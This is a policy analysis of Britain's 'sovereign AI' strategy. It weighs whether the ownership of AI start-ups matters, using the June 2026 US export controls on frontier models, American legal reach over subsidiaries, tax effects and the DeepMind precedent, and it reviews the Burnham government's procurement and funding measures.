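In December 2025 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Kendall to define sovereign AI capability, assess how much of it Britain had and explain how to measure it. Kendall (2025) replied that the term meant ensuring the UK had "what it needs to become a global leader in AI", including computing infrastructure and companies that could compete with established rivals. The rest of the reply listed spending, including £8m for OpenBind, a drug-discovery consortium, and up to £100m to buy British AI chips once they reach a performance standard. Kendall did not assess Britain's capability, explain how to measure it or mention who should own the companies.

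Four months later, Kendall (2026) gave the reasoning in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at RUSI. Britain would reduce its "over dependencies" without trying to build everything itself. It would keep buying the best technology and welcoming foreign investment, and would gain leverage by becoming a "keystone" of the world's technology industry. DSIT's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* described this as doing a few things so well that nobody could ever cut the country out. In May, Sovereign AI promised a "sovereign edge" instead of a "sovereign wall" and named five focus areas: medical research, efficient computing, AI for science, new kinds of model, and AI governance and safety.

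The theory resembles deterrence, in that a foreign government would hesitate to cut Britain off if Britain had something it needed. In a Commons debate in March, a speaker, apparently the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, suggested that if Britain led in protein folding, Google might be less inclined to switch off ChatGPT when Britain sided with Denmark over Greenland (Parallel Parliament, *Technology Sovereignty*, 2026).

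ChatGPT is OpenAI's product, not Google's, but the example's bigger problem is that Britain can't easily threaten to withhold a technology from the American company that owns it. Britain's lead in protein folding comes largely from DeepMind, and Alphabet owns DeepMind and controls Isomorphic. Kendall's example of British hardware was Arm, whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone, but SoftBank of Japan still owns most of Arm. Ministers have some influence over these businesses because their laboratories are in Britain and British law applies to them. But leverage requires some control over what other countries want, so ownership matters more to the government's plan than Kendall's definition suggests.

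### What the critics want

Darling wants the public to own part of the technology and share in the wealth it creates. In the New Statesman he called for "hard public-interest conditions" on private access to public data, energy and land, more public computing power, and support for open-source software. He accepted that no mid-sized economy could stand apart from Washington and Beijing, and proposed that Britain build open models and shared infrastructure with the EU, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the democracies of East Asia.

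Much of this programme doesn't depend on who owns British start-ups. If a hospital runs a downloaded open model on its own computers, no foreign government can switch it off, even if every company in the fund's portfolio has an American parent. Darling's evidence for open source is a Harvard Business School study that associated France's policy of favouring it in public purchasing with 9% to 18% more technology start-ups a year. Other factors may explain the increase, and the figure doesn't measure how many of the start-ups remained French.

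The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has asked for British ownership in one case and for a clearer definition in general. Its June report on government IT, *Rewiring the state* (2026), described dependence on overseas providers as a weakness that adversaries could exploit. According to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* (2026), the MPs wanted the NHS to replace Palantir, the American data company, with its own system or with suppliers that were both UK-owned and UK-based. They also wanted a fixed percentage of procurement budgets to go to UK-based start-ups. Cosine would probably qualify as a UK-based start-up but not as a UK-owned supplier.

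A second committee report came out on 7 July, the same day as Darling's article. The government had declined, on national security grounds, to list the capabilities it wanted. Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty* quotes the MPs as saying that the secrecy probably hid nothing from Russia and China while leaving British technology companies "in the dark". The MPs asked ministers to explain how they would balance domestic capability, dependence on trusted partners and membership of wider alliances. Two days later, Onwurah told the Commons that too many definitions of sovereignty were circulating. The Conservative technology spokesman, Ben Spencer, agreed, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

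The law firm Pinsent Masons offers a very strict definition of sovereignty, under which infrastructure must be operated, housed and governed entirely within one jurisdiction. Any company that rents an American cloud service would fail this test, even if all its shareholders were British.

Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister, thinks the whole debate is "slightly dishonest". He told Koopman (2026) that Britain was of marginal relevance in the contest between the United States and China, and that nobody in their right mind would train a large language model there (*Nick Clegg dismisses UK's sovereign AI push as 'dishonest'*). He blamed energy prices and the government's decision to side with copyright holders. Clegg, who used to run global affairs at Meta, sits on the board of Nscale, a British data-centre company that would benefit from cheaper power. But his complaint about energy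 has some support, as OpenAI cited regulation and energy costs when it withdrew from a British project with Nscale earlier in the year (The Straits Times, *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*).

Two months after Clegg spoke, Cosine announced a plan to train its Lumen Sovereign model in Bristol, which is at least an attempt to do what he said nobody does. His argument also does little to undermine the "sovereign edge", since Kendall never promised a British rival to ChatGPT.

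In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026), who writes about AI policy, uses the phrase "sovereignty theatre" but makes it depend on two assumptions: that the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the United States is too volatile to rely on. He isn't saying that any country without its own frontier model is only pretending to be sovereign. If both assumptions are true, a country needs access to a frontier model that Washington doesn't control. Leicht thinks no single country could build one, because of the cost and the American pressure it would face, so he proposes a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain would be invited, but he doubts it would join reliably, since Washington could offer it data centres and exemptions to stay out.

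Leicht says he is sceptical of these assumptions but still thinks leverage and mutual dependence are the best hope, so his view is closer to Kendall's than his phrase suggests. In his worst case, though, it would hardly matter who owned a few start-ups. A fund that normally invests up to £10m at a time could not buy a frontier laboratory, wherever the laboratory was registered.

### The June 2026 export controls

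On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to restrict access to its most advanced systems, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Tech Diplomacy Now's *Frontier AI Access Restrictions Become a Global Policy Issue* gives the date. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days before the order. Both models returned on 1 July, after 19 days, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

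Leicht writes that the US administration's motive was domestic cybersecurity, and that it chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. He adds that officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies. This is a problem for the leverage theory, because Britain's indispensable niches can restrain US officials only if those officials consider what they might lose.

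Accounts differ on who lost access. In Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, the committee describes the controls as a ban on access by non-US citizens. Darling wrote that Anthropic pulled the models from users worldwide. Both accounts are probably right. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, so Anthropic could not have complied by blocking foreign internet addresses alone. It would have had to check every user's nationality, and withdrawing the models was quicker.

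The administration also limited access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, at first to a small group of American companies and organisations it had approved. A London start-up's parent company could have affected the start-up's access only under that kind of restriction.

| Restriction | London start-up, British parent or none | London start-up, US parent |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from all users (Anthropic, in practice) | Loses access | Loses access |
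| Ban on non-US citizens (Anthropic, as the committee described it) | Loses access, except perhaps for American staff | The same |
| Approved US organisations only (OpenAI) | Loses access | Loses access unless the parent has approval and may share it with a foreign subsidiary |

A shell such as Buildt Inc. was unlikely to be on a short list of approved organisations. Alphabet was more likely to be on one, but it makes its own frontier models, so its subsidiary Isomorphic needed OpenAI's models less than most companies did. These are inferences from the rules, because nobody seems to have published a comparison of how start-ups with and without American parents fared.

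The disruption was probably small, because few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and any that had could presumably go back to Anthropic's older models. But it alarmed MPs because it showed that access could be cut off. Onwurah told the Commons it had proved that "there is actually a kill switch", and concluded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that leverage "may not be sufficient". In October, Stan (2026) reported in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* that George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, was still arguing that the country needed AI of its own that foreigners could not cut off.

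The controls show why a supplier's ownership matters. Users lost Fable 5 because an American company ran it, and who owned the users made little or no difference. The backed companies currently mostly use other firms' technology. If British banks or the armed forces came to rely on one of them as a supplier, Washington's power over that company's parent would matter much more.

### American orders to a British subsidiary

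Suppose Lumen Sovereign succeeds and the US government tells Buildt Inc., apparently Cosine's parent, to stop its British subsidiary from supplying the model to certain customers. Buildt could replace any of the subsidiary's directors who refused.

The US government tried something similar in June 1982, when the Reagan administration banned foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign companies using American technology under licence, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher's government used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to order four companies in Britain to ignore the ban. Three were American subsidiaries. The fourth, John Brown Engineering, was British-owned but built turbines to a General Electric design. The US lifted the ban that November.

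An American parent therefore gives Washington an extra way to apply pressure, and US sanctions on Iran and Cuba still cover American companies' foreign subsidiaries. But British ownership did not protect John Brown, because its product contained American technology. The same could happen to an AI company. The fund shares out access to public supercomputers that run on American chips, with more than 5,000 from Nvidia in Isambard-AI alone. Washington can't easily take back installed chips, but it could restrict the supply of new ones to both British-owned and US-owned users. American export rules also cover anything Odyssey develops in California, whoever owns the company.

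How a company delivers its product may matter more than who owns it. Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet, so the company can withdraw them quickly. Cosine's agents run inside the customer's own systems. An order to its parent, Buildt, could stop updates and support, but copies customers have already installed would probably keep working.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities, with the right legal order, demand data that a communications or cloud provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. Boost argues in *Why Westminster must treat compute as critical national infrastructure* that a data centre in Britain therefore offers no protection if its owner is American. He runs Civo, a British competitor to American cloud companies, but he is right that the law doesn't depend on where the server is.

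An American parent could expose a start-up to such a demand if the start-up provides that kind of service and the parent controls its data. A British-owned start-up that stores its customers' files with Amazon is also exposed, through Amazon. Amazon and Microsoft have almost 80% of the British cloud market, according to Computer Weekly's *Science, Innovation and Technology committee chair questions UK's tech sovereignty approach*, so exposure through a cloud provider is probably more common than exposure through a parent. Cosine may again be better protected than its ownership suggests, because neither it nor its parent needs to hold the files of a customer that runs the software itself.

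Onwurah asked Narayan about these American laws in the spring. He replied on 15 April that companies operating in the UK are subject to UK law. That is true, but a subsidiary's parent company can be subject to American law, which causes difficulty when the two countries' laws conflict. Narayan did not answer a question about whether the government planned to monitor how much public-sector infrastructure depends on foreign cloud services.

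### Profits and tax

A British subsidiary pays British corporation tax on its own profits, its staff pay British income tax, and it can claim British research tax relief, whoever owns it. Most young AI companies have no profits to tax. Ownership makes a difference later, and the effect depends largely on which company in the group owns the technology.

Suppose a group's patents earn £120m a year and its Cambridge laboratory costs £20m to run. If the British company owns the patents, it makes a taxable profit of £100m and pays £25m in tax at the main rate of 25%, or nearer £10m if all the profit qualifies for Britain's lower rate on patent income. If the American parent owns the patents, it might pay the laboratory its costs plus 10% for the same work. The British company then makes a profit of £2m and pays £500,000 in tax.

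A British parent could also put its patents in a foreign subsidiary, but anti-avoidance rules would let the British tax authority tax some of the subsidiary's profits. It cannot tax an American parent's profits in this way. An American parent can therefore reduce Britain's tax revenue, particularly if it is a large group that already owns the technology. The effect is small for a start-up that flips but leaves its patents in the British company, as Fenland normally would.

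When a company is sold, the gain goes to its shareholders, who may not live in the country where its parent is registered. Suppose the two invented companies, Fenland and Marsh, each sell for £400m, and every share earns the same amount. British people hold 80% of Fenland, which counts as US-owned, and receive £320m. They hold 40% of Marsh, which counts as British, and receive £160m. British residents owe capital gains tax on their profit whether their shares are in a Delaware corporation or an English company, while American funds generally owe Britain nothing. Selling Marsh would therefore send more wealth out of the country than selling Fenland.

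### Staff, know-how and DeepMind

A large American parent can make it easier for researchers to leave the country and take their know-how with them. It can offer a researcher a job at headquarters and use the American visa for transfers within a company, which normally requires a year's work for the group abroad. The visa also requires a working business in the United States, not just a registration. Marsh could use it if it opened an office in San Francisco, but Fenland could not, because it has only a Delaware address. Researchers can also resign and join another company.

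DeepMind is the longest-running British test of American ownership. Google bought it in 2014, reportedly for about £400m, and its headquarters are still in London. The founders of Ineffable, Cursive and Isomorphic came from DeepMind, and Hassabis set up Isomorphic while still running the laboratory. If Google had moved DeepMind to California in 2014, these companies might well not be in London.

Google also paid for years of research that made no money. In 2019 it wrote off about £1.1bn that DeepMind owed the group, more than twice the fund's original budget. Probably no British investor would have done that in the 2010s.

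Onwurah draws the opposite lesson. She told the Commons that DeepMind's failure to remain a UK-owned company was one of the things Britain should most regret. She described the company as "going to the US", and control and profits did go there, though its headquarters never moved. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Two years later Google merged the laboratory with its Californian research group, and the combined team now builds Gemini, Google's main AI product. Some people also left Britain, including Mustafa Suleyman, one of the three founders, who started a company in California and now runs Microsoft's AI division.

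DeepMind is good evidence that an American parent can keep a laboratory in Britain for more than a decade, and equally good evidence that Britain has little say in what the laboratory is for. But it is only one case, in which the founder wanted to stay in London and the buyer was very rich. It is also more relevant to Isomorphic, which has the same owner and chief executive, than to Cosine, whose parent seems to have no American laboratory to move people to.

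### A later sale

DeepMind, Arm and Graphcore each had a British company at the top of the group, but this did not prevent their sale to foreign groups. Their shareholders accepted attractive offers. Marsh's American funds would probably accept such an offer too, and so might its British founders.

A Delaware parent may make a sale to an American company slightly quicker, because the buyer's lawyers know Delaware law. Operations in the United States can affect a sale more, since an American government committee can review a foreign company's purchase of an American business on national security grounds. If a British group wanted to buy Odyssey and move its Californian work to Britain, the committee might be able to intervene, as it might if the company being bought were British-owned with similar American operations. A Delaware shell without any American business is probably outside the committee's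 powers.

Isomorphic's position is different because its American parent, Alphabet, already controls it. Unless the minority investors have negotiated a veto, Alphabet could close a laboratory or merge the company into Google without looking for a buyer.

### The Burnham government's policy

According to the Financial Times, Burnham came to power with a plan to stop building AI policy around the large American cloud companies and do more to develop British alternatives. He has since raised AI's status in government, spent more on British companies and favoured British suppliers more openly, but he has not ended the reliance on American suppliers.

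Narayan became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet. The UK government created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, supported by a prime ministerial adviser. It moved the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, to the Cabinet Office. It also announced that its takeover screening unit would move from the Cabinet Office to the business department, whose job includes promoting growth and trade.

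The October Budget included £140m for Sovereign AI, of which an extra £60m was for the fund, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) put the rest, for Sovereign AI's procurement scheme, at £80m. That fits the scheme's later total of £180m, though the Treasury's announcement put the figure at £60m. The Budget also promised a "Data Centre Covenant", which would test important data centres on criteria including their contribution to the UK's economic interests.

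HM Treasury presented the package as a way to make Britain less reliant on technology developed elsewhere. Yet the package's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200m in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models the US government restricted in June. The UK government may reasonably think that the best tools are worth the risk, but losing access for 19 days would be serious for a laboratory that detects biological threats.

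Procurement policy began to change before Burnham arrived. In June 2026 the Starmer government issued Procurement Policy Note 025, which tells central departments to consider national security when buying in four sectors, including AI. For AI, it covers hardware, critical infrastructure uses and systems that handle sensitive personal data, where the AI is worth at least £5m or is a substantial part of a contract that size, according to Mondaq's *Procuring With Strategic Intent And A Focus On National Security*. The fund's first two contracts seem too small to be covered.

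Under the note, departments can set aside the usual procurement rules to choose British bidders only where national security justifies it, case by case. Mondaq's *UK Public Procurement* explains that even then, departments may owe equal treatment to suppliers from countries with which Britain has a procurement treaty. The United States is one of those countries.

In October the Burnham government went further on defence. Overseas firms that win contracts over £50m may have to invest up to the full value of the contract in Britain, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence contracts to prioritise British jobs and skills*. They can do this by hiring, opening factories, buying from British suppliers or transferring technology. Darling wanted similar conditions on the fund's support. The government has accepted the principle for large defence suppliers but is not known to have applied it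 to the start-ups it funds.

The effect on who gets public money is still small. Of the government's 12 most important technology suppliers, only Capita is UK-based, according to techUK's *Only one of the government’s 12 key tech suppliers is UK-based* (2026). Public bodies paid the 12 companies a projected £5.5bn in the last financial year, about 30 times the total budget of the fund's procurement scheme. A more visible test comes in February 2027, when the government can use a break clause to end Palantir's NHS contract.

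Burnham's government does not seem to have published a definition of a British company. Ministers describe Arondite and Doubleword as British, but the scheme that chose them had no ownership test. In June, before Burnham took office, HM Treasury's *Government procurement to prioritise national security* described the recipients of £5bn of contracts as "British firms" in one place and "British founded-firms" in another. The second description would include DeepMind. techUK, the tech industry's trade body, wants the government to prioritise "British outcomes, not British origins" by judging companies on what they build, whom they employ and what they invest in the UK. This preference is unsurprising because many of techUK's members are foreign-owned, but it matches how the fund already chooses companies.

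The lack of a definition will matter more as the government attaches money and obligations to the word. If Cosine won a £60m defence contract, officials would have to decide whether it was a British company to favour or an overseas one that had to invest in Britain in return.
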